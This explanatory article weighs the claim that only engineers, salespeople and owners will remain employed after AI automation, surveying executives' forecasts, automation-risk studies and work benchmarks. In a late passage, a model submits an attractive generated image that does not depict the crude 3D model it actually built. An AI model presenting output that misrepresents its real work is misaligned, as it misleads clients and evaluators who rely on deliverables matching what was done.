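# Which occupations would remain after widespread AI automation? The claim that only engineers, salespeople and owners are left

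## What does the claim say, and what would it mean for an occupation to remain?

The three-role claim is that widespread automation by artificial intelligence (AI) will leave only engineers, salespeople and owners in work. It is one of several short lists, most from 2026, in which executives and commentators sort workers by how they expect AI agents (programs that carry out many-step work with little supervision) to affect them. The originator of this exact list is unknown. The most similar scheme from a named person is one that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare, published in May 2026 after cutting about a fifth of the company's staff.

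The claim has a different reason for each role. Engineers stay because somebody has to build the AI systems and check their output. Salespeople stay because customers buy from a person they trust. Owners stay because someone has to answer to a court or a client for the business's results, and because the machines and the money behind them belong to somebody.

These reasons have little in common. The case for engineers depends on what AI cannot yet do reliably, so it weakens as AI gets better at checking its own work. The case for salespeople depends on what buyers like, and could hold even if AI sold better than any person. The case for owners depends on law and property, since skill alone does not make a machine liable for a collapsed bridge or give it title to a factory. So the claim could turn out right about one role and wrong about the other two. Owners also fit poorly in a list of jobs,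 because holding shares in a company is not work. Answering for results is work, but many people do it without owning the organization they work for, such as a hired site manager or a hospital's chief pharmacist.

### Tasks, occupations and exposure

A receptionist at a dental practice books appointments, sends reminders, takes payments, writes to insurers and calms nervous patients. Each of these pieces of work is a task, and together they make up a recognised job, or occupation. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. If AI could do or speed up everything the receptionist does except calming patients, exposure would be four tasks in five, or 80%, counting each task equally.

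Automation means that AI does a task in place of a person, as when a voice agent answers the telephone and books a check-up. Augmentation means that AI helps a person who still does the task, as when a receptionist asks for a draft letter to an insurer, corrects the treatment code and sends it. An occupation with a high exposure figure may see automation, augmentation or neither. In a 2025 brief quoted by the trade site Salesforce Ben, the United Nations' International Labour Organization estimated that one worker in four worldwide is in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI. It expected most jobs to change rather than disappear, because they still need human input.

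### The lists with names attached

On 7 May 2026 Cloudflare announced that it was laying off 1,100 people. It had just reported record quarterly revenue of $639.8 million, up 34% on the year before, according to Ellison's *Cloudflare Cut 1,100 Jobs*. Two weeks later Prince explained the decision in a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece, "How I Choose Which Cloudflare Employees to Replace With AI". He divided employees into builders, sellers and measurers, categories he took from Peter Drucker's 1954 book *The Practice of Management*. According to HR Reporter's *‘Who did I decide to replace with AI?’*, builders create products, sellers sell them, and measurers do everything else, which for Prince covers finance, legal, compliance, internal audit, revenue recognition, operations and middle management. Most of the people he laid off were measurers.

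On measurers, Prince argued that AI can now track an organisation in more detail and more precisely than the best employee. His main example was internal audit, where AI systems that continuously audit every business risk would replace a team that used to examine a handful of risk areas each quarter. He argued the opposite about builders, saying that if AI makes an engineer ten times as productive, he wants to hire as many engineers as he can find. The Decoder reports him as arguing that sellers are safe because humans still control budgets and prefer to buy from other humans.

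This claim is weaker than the three-role claim in two respects. Prince cut the number of measurers but kept some, so each remaining manager oversees more people. He also expects Cloudflare's total headcount to keep growing. The company had a record number of open positions and took on 1,111 paid interns for the summer, most of whom he expected to offer full-time jobs. Prince was describing a change in the mix of roles, although he also predicted that such cuts would likely become the norm within a year.

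There is some reason to doubt that AI explains the cuts. Angelo (2026), in *Cloudflare posted record revenue, then cut 20% of its workforce*, reports that some business leaders suspect "AI-washing", where a company cuts staff for some other reason and blames AI. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks that essentially every large company has too many staff and that AI now gives them a "silver bullet excuse". Cloudflare's record revenue is evidence that it didn't need to save money, but it could still have been overstaffed, since a company can grow quickly and employ more people than it needs.

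A bigger problem for Prince's list is that exposure to AI does not separate the people he kept from the people he let go. Angelo compares the list with a study by the AI developer Anthropic, which found that AI could in theory already complete most of the tasks in finance, legal and management roles. This fits the cuts, but the study found the same for engineers and sales representatives. Any argument that engineers and salespeople will remain therefore has to rest on something else, such as how much more software customers would buy if it became cheaper, or whom they would rather buy it from.

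Peter Hinssen's *The People Who Will Not Be Replaced by AI* defends the measurers with Douglas Adams's story of the planet Golgafrincham. Its people shipped off their telephone sanitisers, management consultants and others they considered parasites, and those who stayed behind then died of a disease caught from a dirty telephone. Hinssen argues that many functions look like bureaucracy until they are gone. A comic story is not evidence, but it illustrates a limit on what Prince could know. Two weeks after the layoffs, he could report that Cloudflare was closing its books faster, but not yet which mistakes the departed staff would have caught.

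Zeb Evans, chief executive of ClickUp, a $4 billion maker of productivity software, made a cut of similar size. The Next Web's *ClickUp cuts 22 per cent of staff* describes his plan for a "100x org", in which AI agents outnumber employees three to one and the roles needed at the highest level differ fundamentally from the old ones. Evans said the savings would go to the people who stay, through salary bands of $1 million. Unlike Prince's scheme, this plan suggests that the remaining workers might be few and very well paid.

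Cuts like these seem unusual even among companies that use AI. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use the company's Claude models. The interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles around it. Anthropic's customers are not a random sample of employers, but the reduced hiring matters here because it can shrink an occupation for years without anyone in it losing a job.

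Clara Shih has seen the change from the side of the companies selling the tools. She ran Salesforce's AI business, then built a group at Meta whose agents answer customers' messages on behalf of businesses, and left in spring 2026 to start the New Work Foundation, a non-profit for entry-level workers. In October 2026 the Telugu-language news outlet Andhrajyothy reported her forecast of three groups:

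- People who build AI, by designing and training models or developing products on top of them. Shih expects demand for their skills to last.
- People who use AI to do their own work faster. Many workers belong here, but Shih thinks the group is smaller than most people suppose, and shrinking.
- People whom AI manages. Uber drivers and DoorDash couriers already work this way, and Shih sees the practice spreading to customer support and sales development.

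A headline in the Malayalam-language outlet Mathrubhumi (2026) recast Shih's categories as "only three types of jobs" in future. Unlike Prince, Shih sorts workers by how they relate to AI, whatever their occupation. A nurse who dictates notes to an AI system and a lawyer who uses one to search old cases would both count as users. Almost any occupation could therefore remain under Shih's scheme, and Andhrajyothy reports that she expects jobs to change more than to disappear.

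Shih came closer to the three-role claim in an interview two months earlier, Platformer's *How AI agents "radicalized" a top Meta exec into quitting her job*. She predicted that software engineers would multiply and take over legal, marketing and accounting work, because training in computer science teaches the habits of mind needed to set up systems of agents and evaluate their output, though she admitted to being biased. She also estimated that about one corporate role in five consists of preparing something for a colleague, such as a brief, a slide deck or an order form. She thinks those roles are in trouble because the colleague who is accountable for the outcome and deals with the outside world may find it quicker to use AI than to coordinate with several helpers.

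Her examples of that accountable colleague are a salesperson with a customer, a recruiter with a candidate, and a senior lawyer with a regulator. Under the three-role claim, salespeople and owners remain because of relationships and accountability. On Shih's account, recruiters and some lawyers would remain for the same reasons, but the claim leaves them out. Her experience at Meta also weakens the case for engineers. She watched a product team that had needed user researchers, designers, product managers and three kinds of engineer shrink to one or two people and a prototype.

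The economics writer Noah Smith offers a third set of names in Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*, but only for the near future; he concedes that AI may eventually replace all human jobs. Salarymen are generalists, named after the Japanese employees whom companies used to rotate through personnel, accounting and product design. Smith expects companies to want them because AI's strengths and weaknesses are uneven and keep shifting, so somebody has to keep finding and filling the gaps. Specialists hold jobs whose tasks one person must do together, an idea Smith takes from a theory by the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu. He expects small businesspeople to multiply because AI lets one person or a handful do what used to take a larger team.

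Smith's small businesspeople give the three-role claim some support because they are owners, though they run an AI "team", sell directly to the consumer and need not hold much capital. But Smith also expects there to be many salarymen, who don't fit the claim because they are employees who do not primarily build systems, sell anything or own the firm.

The shortest list is in a Scientific American essay. It includes only one remaining job, the "human feedback provider", who helps AI understand what people want and when they want it.

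| List | Engineers | Salespeople | Owners | Others on the list | Who is speaking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three-role claim | Stay | Stay | Stay | None | No known originator |
| Prince | Stay, as builders | Stay, as sellers | Not listed | Measurers, whom AI largely replaces | Chief executive who had just made the cuts |
| Shih | Stay, if they build AI | No group of their own; AI manages some | Not listed | People who use AI; people whom AI manages | Former head of AI products, now running a non-profit |
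| Smith | Stay for now, with changed tasks | Not listed | Stay, as small businesspeople | Salarymen; specialists | Economics writer |
| Scientific American | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Human feedback providers | Essayists on AI |

None of the named lists contains all three roles. Engineers have the widest support, while only Prince's list includes salespeople outright. The forecasters' own trades also do well in their forecasts. Shih, who trained as a computer scientist, expects engineers to absorb other professions. Smith, who writes a blog, cites bloggers as an example of specialists whose jobs are holding up. Both have watched the tools up close in their own line of work, and probably know it better than the occupations they expect to shrink.

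### Three meanings of "remain"

Saying that an occupation will remain could mean that it will still exist, still employ many people, or still pay well. Taxi driving still exists and employs more people than before, but it no longer pays well. Shih, who borrows the analysis from the economist David Autor, points out that satellite navigation automated the expert part of the job, knowing the way. Almost anyone could then become a driver, and ride-hailing platforms such as Uber made it easy to start. The number of drivers rose, demand for rides eventually levelled off, and in New York and London, by Shih's account, a driver now earns less than a living wage.

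Autor's analysis, as Shih relays it, has two other cases. In translation and customer service, AI automates a large share of the tasks and displaces enough people that the occupation is no longer a good one to enter, though some workers stay. In the other case, where Shih puts software engineers and radiologists, AI takes over routine tasks that slowed people down, workers move on to harder problems, and cheaper output increases demand. ClickUp's plan to have fewer employees on far higher salaries is roughly the reverse of what happened to taxi drivers.

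Shih's own record shows what a forecast can miss if it considers only whether an occupation will exist. In Primack (2016), *These are the Jobs that Artificial Intelligence Will Eliminate First*, she sorted jobs into three "buckets" and put drivers among those almost certain to disappear, because of autonomous vehicles. Ten years later, drivers were her standard example of people whom AI manages. The 2016 forecast may still come true, but in the meantime drivers' pay has changed, and so has who gives them instructions.

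If "remain" means "exist", a single working nurse or roofer would refute the three-role claim. If it means "employ many people", the claim is a startling forecast that most workers will be engineers, salespeople or owners. If it means "pay well", any number of people could still do other work, as long as it paid poorly. A defender of the claim can switch between these meanings without noticing. For example, they might respond to evidence of a million care workers by saying that care work is badly paid, which may be true but is a different claim.

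Prince's reason for keeping engineers doesn't establish that Cloudflare will need as many of them as before. If each engineer gets ten times as much done, the company will need the same number only if it can use ten times as much engineering.

It is also unclear when an occupation has changed so much that it should count as a new one. Smith writes that software engineers, who until recently spent much of their time writing code, now mainly check and maintain code that AI has written. Some engineers among his readers objected strongly. One replied that engineers define and solve problems and that coding was always incidental; another said that nobody describes carpenters who use nail guns as checkers of nailed wood. These readers think the occupation has barely changed, while Smith thinks the work is different and only the name is the same. A statistician would count the same number of software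 engineers either way, but some of the current engineers could drop out of the occupation even if it remains, because, as Smith observes, the people who were best at writing code are not always the best at checking it.

### From one firm to an economy

Prince and Evans chose whom to keep at two software companies. Such companies employ few nurses, roofers or primary school teachers, so their choices provide almost no information about those occupations. Employers also can't all copy these choices. The Next Web (2026) questions whether all companies could absorb a 45% expansion in engineering while cutting a fifth of their staff, and notes that Prince's scheme assumes AI is reliable enough to replace human judgement in oversight, which researchers still dispute. One company can hire as many engineers as it can find, but if all companies tried this at once, they would compete for the same engineers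 until universities and employers trained more. The law may also limit such cuts. HR Reporter mentions a recent Chinese court ruling that employers cannot dismiss staff solely to replace them with AI.

A worker's category in Prince's scheme also depends on the employer. An accountant in Cloudflare's finance department is a measurer, but one doing much the same tasks at an accounting firm is a builder, because the firm sells that work. A chief executive can use these categories to decide whom to lay off, but they do not show whether accountancy will remain as an occupation, because the answer would differ by employer.

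## How many jobs do forecasters expect AI to eliminate, and how have earlier forecasts done?

Forecasts for the whole economy range from slight job growth to the loss of almost all jobs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), in *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026), expects US employment to grow 3.1% from 2024 to 2034. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, expects AI to take 99% of jobs by about 2030. Earlier forecasters did fairly well at identifying which occupations would grow slowly. Job losses on the scale of their headline numbers have not happened, although some of these forecasters never predicted job losses.

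Forecasters reach these numbers in three main ways. Academics have scored occupations by how easily machines could do them, then added up the people in the high-scoring ones. Consultancies and statistical agencies ask employers about their plans or project employment trends. People who run AI companies mostly rely on their own judgement. The results are hard to compare because a forecaster may be estimating the work that a machine could do, the jobs that employers will cut, or the change in total employment once people have found other work.

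### Scoring occupations

In the most famous estimate, Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) put 47% of US employment at high risk of computerisation. A group of machine-learning researchers first read the US Labor Department's descriptions of 70 occupations. They gave an occupation a 1 if "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about.

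That left 632 occupations without a label. Frey and Osborne believed that three kinds of work would hold machines back: handling objects in cluttered or irregular places, coming up with original ideas, and dealing with people. The Labor Department's database rates every occupation on nine measures of such work, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. A statistical model learned from the 70 labelled occupations how these ratings relate to the labels. It then gave each of the 702 occupations a score, *f*, and converted the score into a probability, *p*:

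*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

A score of zero gives a probability of 50%, and higher scores give higher probabilities. Occupations that require little originality or social skill tended to score high.

To test the model, Frey and Osborne trained it on half the labelled occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this with 100 random splits. It scored about 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The experts' labels therefore followed a consistent pattern, but they could still be wrong, because experts who all overestimated what robots can do in the same way would have produced an equally good fit.

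Finally, Frey and Osborne counted the workers in every occupation with a probability of automation above 70%. These workers made up 47% of employment, or about 65 million jobs. Frey and Osborne described the jobs as "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", but wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many would actually be automated. Their method ignores wages, regulation and public resistance, which affect whether employers adopt the technology, and leaves out any jobs the technology creates.

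Many readers missed these caveats. *Oops the predicted 47 percent of job loss from AI didn't happen* (2022), by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, describes the paper as estimating that technology would likely eliminate 47% of US jobs within 20 years. ITIF then checks employment against this prediction, which the paper does not make.

### Why a second study found 9%

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries*, got a much lower figure by scoring workers individually. They used an international survey in which people report what they do at work. For the American respondents, they estimated how a worker's tasks, education, pay and other characteristics predict the score that Frey and Osborne had given the worker's occupation. They then used this relationship to score each surveyed worker in 21 countries. In the United States, 9% of workers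 scored above 70%. The average across the 21 countries was also 9%, and national figures ranged from 6% in Korea and Estonia to 12% in Austria and Germany.

The difference arises because Arntz and colleagues took account of what individual workers do. The 2013 paper gives bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, so all of them count towards the 47%. But Arntz and colleagues found that only 24% of these clerks do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact, both of which are hard to automate. For retail salespeople, the 2013 probability is 92%, but only 4% work without either. With the individual-level method, most scores move towards the middle, and few stay above 70%.

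Some of the drop to the lower figure probably comes from the statistical method. An imperfect model's predictions vary less than the values they are meant to match, so fewer of them pass a high cut-off even if the average hasn't changed. A worker whose score falls from 75% to 65% is no longer counted, though the job is hardly any safer.

Face-to-face contact may also protect jobs less than it seems to. A shop assistant's conversations with customers keep the job safe only while customers come to the shop. Frey and Osborne give several examples of firms that redesigned work to avoid a task that was difficult to automate. Kiva Systems, which made warehouse robots, stuck bar codes to the floor so that the robots could navigate. Builders who make parts of a house in a factory no longer need a robot that can work on a muddy site.

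The 9% and 47% figures both depend on the same 70 labels, so one is not an independent check on the other. The fivefold difference comes from how the researchers extended the labels and whom they counted. Carl Benedikt Frey still defended the original forecast in 2020, telling the New Statesman it was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there". The title of Meyer (2023), *‘Generative AI is not yet an automation technology’*, indicates that he and Osborne were more cautious about the newest technology by 2023.

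### What happened to the occupations at risk

Neither study predicted actual losses, but both imply that employment should do worse in occupations with high scores, and so far it has. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) covers 21 countries from 2012 to 2019 and uses the organisation's own risk scores, which put 14% of jobs at high risk. Employment grew by 6% in the riskier half of occupations and by 18% in the safer half. In one group of clerical workers, it fell by 13.5%.

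The scores were much less reliable for individual occupations. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk, with half of their jobs in the high-risk category. Over the next seven years, their numbers grew faster than those of any occupation except computing professionals.

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) tested the original 2013 scores against US data for 2019 to 2024. Employment did worse in high-risk and medium-risk occupations than in low-risk ones, while wages rose in all three groups. Automation may not have caused the gap, because the pandemic hit many low-paid, in-person jobs during this period. The study also found that employment and wages grew in the occupations where AI chatbots are most applicable.

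A 2022 BLS review examined occupations that writers on automation often cite as doomed. It compared their growth in the decade before 2009 with their growth from 2008 to 2018 and with official projections to 2029, and found little sign that job losses had sped up. The figures end before chatbots arrived, so they can't settle what happens next. The review also found a counting mistake that could easily recur. Some forecasts of the effects of self-driving trucks counted three million drivers, but only 1.7 million of them drove heavy trucks, and some of those delivered cement locally, a poor fit for a technology best suited to long motorway routes.

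A worse problem with using the 2013 scores to predict the future is that the obstacles to automation they were based on have shrunk. Frey and Osborne thought that a computer would need a human-like store of knowledge to make a subtle joke. Broady and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which people rated jokes by ChatGPT 3.5, by then an old model, at least as funny as jokes written by people. They also list writing, editing and programming among the occupations now highly susceptible to automation, although many such jobs were scored as fairly safe in 2013.

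Forecasts differ on which workers are most at risk. The 2013 paper predicted that machines would mainly replace low-paid workers with little education, and that automation would then slow for some years before reaching creative and social work. Most of the AI executives who have made forecasts since 2025 mention office workers first.

### Asking employers and projecting trends

In a 2026 survey of 825 senior executives by the consultancy Mercer, 99% of chief executives expected AI to reduce headcount at least slightly within two years, according to IBTimes UK's *99% of CEOs Expect AI Layoffs by 2028* (2026). This is a share of chief executives, not of jobs, and one who expected to cut one post in a thousand would count towards it. Chief executives know their own plans best, but they don't know whether the people they let go will find work elsewhere.

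Official projections try to cover the whole economy. BLS economists study recent employment trends and new technology in each occupation, and their models allow for population growth, which usually raises demand for workers. The agency has also started to publish its reasoning about AI, with case studies of particular occupations in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025). It currently projects that total US employment will rise from 170.0 million in 2024 to 175.2 million in 2034.

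Within that total, the BLS expects office and administrative support to lose about 762,000 jobs, or 3.9%, and sales occupations to lose about 298,000, or 2.0%. The sales category includes cashiers and shop assistants as well as people who negotiate software contracts, and retail accounts for much of the decline the agency expects across industries. The sales forecast is therefore weaker evidence against the three-role claim than it appears.

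This method's main weakness is that it assumes gradual change. Frey and Osborne pointed out that the agency's projections reflect normal technological progress and leave out breakthroughs that might seem conjectural. *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* (Heppner, 2024) found that past projections often got the direction of change right but consistently underestimated its size. For example, the agency had expected the long decline in secretarial work to level off. If that pattern holds, office jobs will fall by more than 3.9%, though the record gives no reason to expect a collapse.

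The McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, estimated in September 2026 that the US economy will displace about 36 million jobs by 2035 and create about 41 million (reported in Ganglani, 2026, *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%*). The net gain of five million is almost the same as in the official projections, though the forecast could accurately be reported as either 36 million jobs lost or five million gained. McKinsey expects more disruption than the official projections do, with about 11 million workers having to change occupation and only about one displaced worker in seven having a smooth path to a new job.

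### Forecasts from inside the AI industry

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within a few years, according to *AI Is Coming for All of Our Jobs* (In These Times). The forecast became broader as journalists repeated it. *AI expert says it's 'not a question' that AI will take over* (Burleigh, 2025) reports it as half of white-collar roles within five years, with unemployment of up to 20%. *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) reports Amodei as saying that AI could wipe out all white-collar jobs. The first version is far narrower because it leaves out experienced office workers. In June 2025 Jim Farley, who runs the carmaker Ford, went further than that version and predicted that AI would replace half of all white-collar workers in the United States.

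In September 2025, according to Burleigh, Yampolskiy predicted that AI agents and humanoid robots would replace workers in almost every occupation within five years, pushing unemployment to 99%. He argues that retraining works only if some occupations are safe, and he thinks none are. In his own field, he says, advisers told students to learn to code, then to become experts in writing instructions for AI, and AI soon got better at both. His argument is about what AI will be able to do and mostly leaves out how quickly employers will buy robots and governments will allow them, though a five-year deadline depends heavily on both.

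Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China who now runs the AI company 01.AI, predicted in 2017 that AI would displace half of all jobs by 2027. In 2019 he gave a lower figure of about 40% of jobs worldwide within 15 years. Ma (2024), in *Top VC Kai-Fu Lee says his prediction that AI will displace 50%*, reports that he still considered the 2017 prediction "uncannily accurate" three years before its deadline. In December 2026 he said that 40% now looked "very conservative" because language models and agents had improved faster than he expected. Ganglani reports that he considers analysis, brainstorming and strategy the most at risk, along with much of the work of carrying out plans.

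Other executives softened their forecasts in 2026. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said in May that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then than it had, and that his "intuitions were just off". Mustafa Suleyman, head of AI at Microsoft, said in February that AI would fully automate white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. In June he explained that he expected AI to help people complete those tasks without replacing their roles. Mousicos lists Amodei among those who softened their forecasts in May, but doesn't give Amodei's reasons.

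Altman's change of mind is more informative than Suleyman's because Altman compared a forecast with what had happened and admitted that it was wrong. Suleyman's clarification relies on the difference between tasks and jobs, which was already in his wording, but he still retreated from predicting automation to predicting augmentation.

Jensen Huang draws the same distinction in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks, not jobs*. Huang runs Nvidia, which sells AI chips, so he has good reason to calm the public. Executives who warn of mass unemployment may also have a commercial motive. Wilkins (2026), *Chinese Boss Says AI Will Replace Over 40 Percent of All Jobs*, describes the criticism that US executives and commentators use such warnings to make American models look powerful. Since alarm and reassurance can both help an AI company, a forecaster's commercial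 interest is a reason to give the forecast less weight, but not to assume that it is too high or too low.

### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | What it counts | Figure | By when | Who remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | US jobs in occupations that machines could take over | 47% | "Perhaps a decade or two" | Mainly managers, teachers, health workers, artists, engineers and scientists |
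| Arntz and colleagues, 2016 | Jobs at high risk, scored worker by worker | 9% | No date of its own | Mainly people with more education or more contact with others |
| Lee, 2017 | Jobs displaced | 50% | 2027 | Not specified |
| Lee, 2019, revised in 2026 | Jobs displaced worldwide | 40%, now "a larger number" | 2034 in the original | People who direct AI and answer for it |
| Amodei, 2025 | Entry-level white-collar jobs eliminated | 50% | About 2030 | Not specified |
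| Yampolskiy, 2025 | Unemployment | 99% | About 2030 | People whom customers prefer to a machine |
| Suleyman, February 2026, since softened | White-collar tasks automated | All | February to August 2027 | Not specified |
| Mercer, 2026 | Chief executives who expect any cut in headcount | 99% | 2028 | Not specified |
| BLS, 2026 | Net change in US jobs | Up 3.1% | 2034 | Most occupations; office and sales work shrinks |
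| McKinsey, 2026 | US jobs displaced and created | 36 million displaced, 41 million created | 2035 | Not specified |

Lee's 2017 forecast is the closest to its deadline, and it is almost certainly wrong unless "displace" means only that AI could do the work. Fortune (2026) reported US unemployment of 4.3% in February 2026 and about 55,000 layoffs connected to AI in 2025, or roughly one American job in 3,000. The layoff figure leaves out reduced hiring, but no plausible correction for that would raise it to the half of jobs that Lee forecast.

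Amodei's and Yampolskiy's forecasts run to about 2030. Unemployment is 4.3%, so reaching Amodei's 20% or Yampolskiy's 99% by then would take a sudden change rather than a continuation of the trend. AI has been improving fast enough that one can't rule this out. Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs could also come true without much effect on overall unemployment, because those jobs are a small part of the economy.

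Few forecasters say which occupations would remain, and none concludes that only engineers, salespeople and owners would. The 2013 paper comes closest to the claim on engineers, whom it rates as fairly safe because their work is creative, but it also predicts that algorithms trained on large collections of code will eventually write programs better than people do. It rates chief executives, teachers and actors as safe too, while its ratings for salespeople vary with how much social skill the job requires.

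Yampolskiy expects the only remaining jobs to be those that customers, "for whatever reason", want a human to do. These might include some sales jobs, but he considers programming already lost to AI. Lee thinks companies will need a person to direct the AI workers on every consequential task, because AI "can't take accountability". He calls this role "the most important job category in the company". Owners are included in the three-role claim for the same reason, but the person Lee describes answers to the shareholders and doesn't have to be an owner.

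## Which tasks and skills is AI taking over now?

AI already does much of the writing, coding and document work that people do at a computer, often to a professional's standard if someone gives it a clear brief and the right files. It is far less reliable on whole projects that involve design, video or 3D models, and there is little evidence about tasks that consist of dealing with people. Estimates of how much AI can do depend heavily on the method. In 2026 the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, matched or beat professionals 85% of the time in one test and 6% in another.

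### What AI could do

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, scored the 19,265 tasks in the US Labor Department's occupational database, the source that Frey and Osborne had used ten years earlier. They counted a task as exposed if a language model would at least halve the time a person needs for it, with no loss of quality. Each task got one of three grades:

- E0: no exposure. AI would save less than half the time, or make the result worse.
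- E1: the model alone, in an ordinary chat window, would halve the time.
- E2: the model alone would not, but somebody could build software on top of it that would, such as a tool that searches a company's documents.

Suppose a woman who runs a one-person software business writes a script to move customer records into a new database. This task is E1 because the rubric lists code that replaces manual work among the things a model can do unaided.

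The second is negotiating a contract with a customer, one of the rubric's worked examples. Eloundou and colleagues grade it E2. Each side could write down its point of view and let a model resolve the dispute, but many people would have to agree to work that way.

The third task is deciding whether to lease a bigger office. A model on its own has no access to her accounts or current rents, so this can't be E1. Software that looked up both could plausibly halve the time she spends on the decision, so the task is E2. She would still sign the lease and owe the rent, but the grade doesn't reflect that. A doctor's prescription is also E2 under the rubric, even though the doctor must make the final decision.

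Eloundou and colleagues use the grades to calculate each occupation's exposure in three ways. They count only the E1 tasks, add the E2 tasks at half weight, or add them at full weight. If the business owner did only these three tasks, her exposure would be 33%, 67% or 100%, respectively.

Counting added software matters almost as much for the whole US economy. The model alone would halve the time for about 15% of tasks. With added software, the share is 47% according to human annotators and 56% according to GPT-4, which graded the tasks separately. Most of the exposure in 2023 therefore depended on software that people had yet to build, much of which now exists. The annotators had to assume a model that could take in no more than 2,000 words at a time and had no information about the past year, so their grades probably understate what current systems can do.

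The grades are not very reliable for individual tasks. Human annotators and GPT-4 agreed 81% of the time on whether a task was E1. But each gave that grade to only about 15% of tasks, and they would have agreed about 75% of the time if they had picked those tasks at random. The humans and GPT-4 agreed much more closely on whole occupations. The human annotators knew AI well but mostly did not work in the occupations they were grading.

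Occupations that rely on programming and writing had the highest exposure, while 34 occupations, including stonemasons, dishwashers and motorcycle mechanics, had no exposed tasks. Sales is harder to interpret because annotators were instructed to give E0 (no exposure) to any task that needs a high degree of human interaction, such as an in-person demonstration. A salesperson who spends the week visiting customers will therefore have low exposure by definition, so the score isn't evidence that customers would refuse to buy from a machine.

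### What AI does well in tests

Exposure grades are guesses about tasks that the graders have not tried to automate. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, tested AI models on assignments based on professionals' own work and had other professionals mark the results. It covers 44 occupations done mostly on a computer, from the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks, which take a professional about seven hours each. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a quote for a prospective client from a price list and a set of health standards.

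For 220 of these tasks, an expert in the occupation compared and ranked unlabelled pieces of work, usually taking more than an hour. The score is the share of comparisons in which the expert rated the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The blinding was imperfect because one model, Grok, occasionally mentioned its own name. Experts also disagreed in 29% of comparisons, so small differences in score mean little.

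The best model in the first round, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. By February 2026 the top score was 74%, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* later reported 84.9% for that model. AI has kept improving since. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks newer models against each other on the same tasks, and puts Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, first. Under the usual rating formula, its lead over Claude Opus 5, released two months earlier, means it would win about 69% of comparisons between the two. The ranking doesn't include human work, so it can't be used to update the 84.9% figure.

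*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on 240 whole projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for paying clients, and got a very different result. One project was to make a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of the earbuds' features. Another was to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for specified instruments. Three evaluators compared each AI version with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI version as the commissioned work.

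The best AI agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. It would have earned $1,720 of the roughly $144,000 that the freelancers charged. Evaluators found that 46% of the AI deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. One video lasted eight seconds instead of the eight minutes the client had asked for.

The newest results, from July 2026, are in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. Some of the improvement came from the set-up, which now gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised its drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the others. Anthropic has released two newer versions of Fable since July, so the current success rate is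 probably higher.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the work | Assignments written by professionals | Projects that freelancers had completed |
| Usual output | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | Designs, 3D models, video and audio |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What the judges decide | Which piece of work is better | Whether a client would accept it in place of the freelancer's |
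| Best score in the first round, 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

### Why the two tests disagree

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) suggests two reasons for the gap: the freelance projects take people longer, and AI is generally weaker at images, sound and video than at text. The July results cast doubt on the first reason, because within the Remote Labor Index the agents did no worse, and if anything slightly better, on projects that had taken people longer. For example, the agents can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

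The type of output explains more of the difference between the two scores. Mazeika and colleagues needed projects that evaluators could inspect in a web browser, so they left out back-end software development, which produces little that can be viewed that way. This removed some of the work AI does best and left a sample with a lot of animation, product design and architecture. GDPval has the opposite slant because its tasks are mostly research and writing. Neither score is a good estimate of the share of all computer work that AI can do.

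Agents also struggle to check visual work. In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced a crude 3D model with no surface textures, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that did not show the model. An evaluator would notice the mismatch only by opening the 3D file.

The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators accepted 6.3%. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, which suggests that AI judges are better at comparing models than at deciding whether work is good enough to sell.

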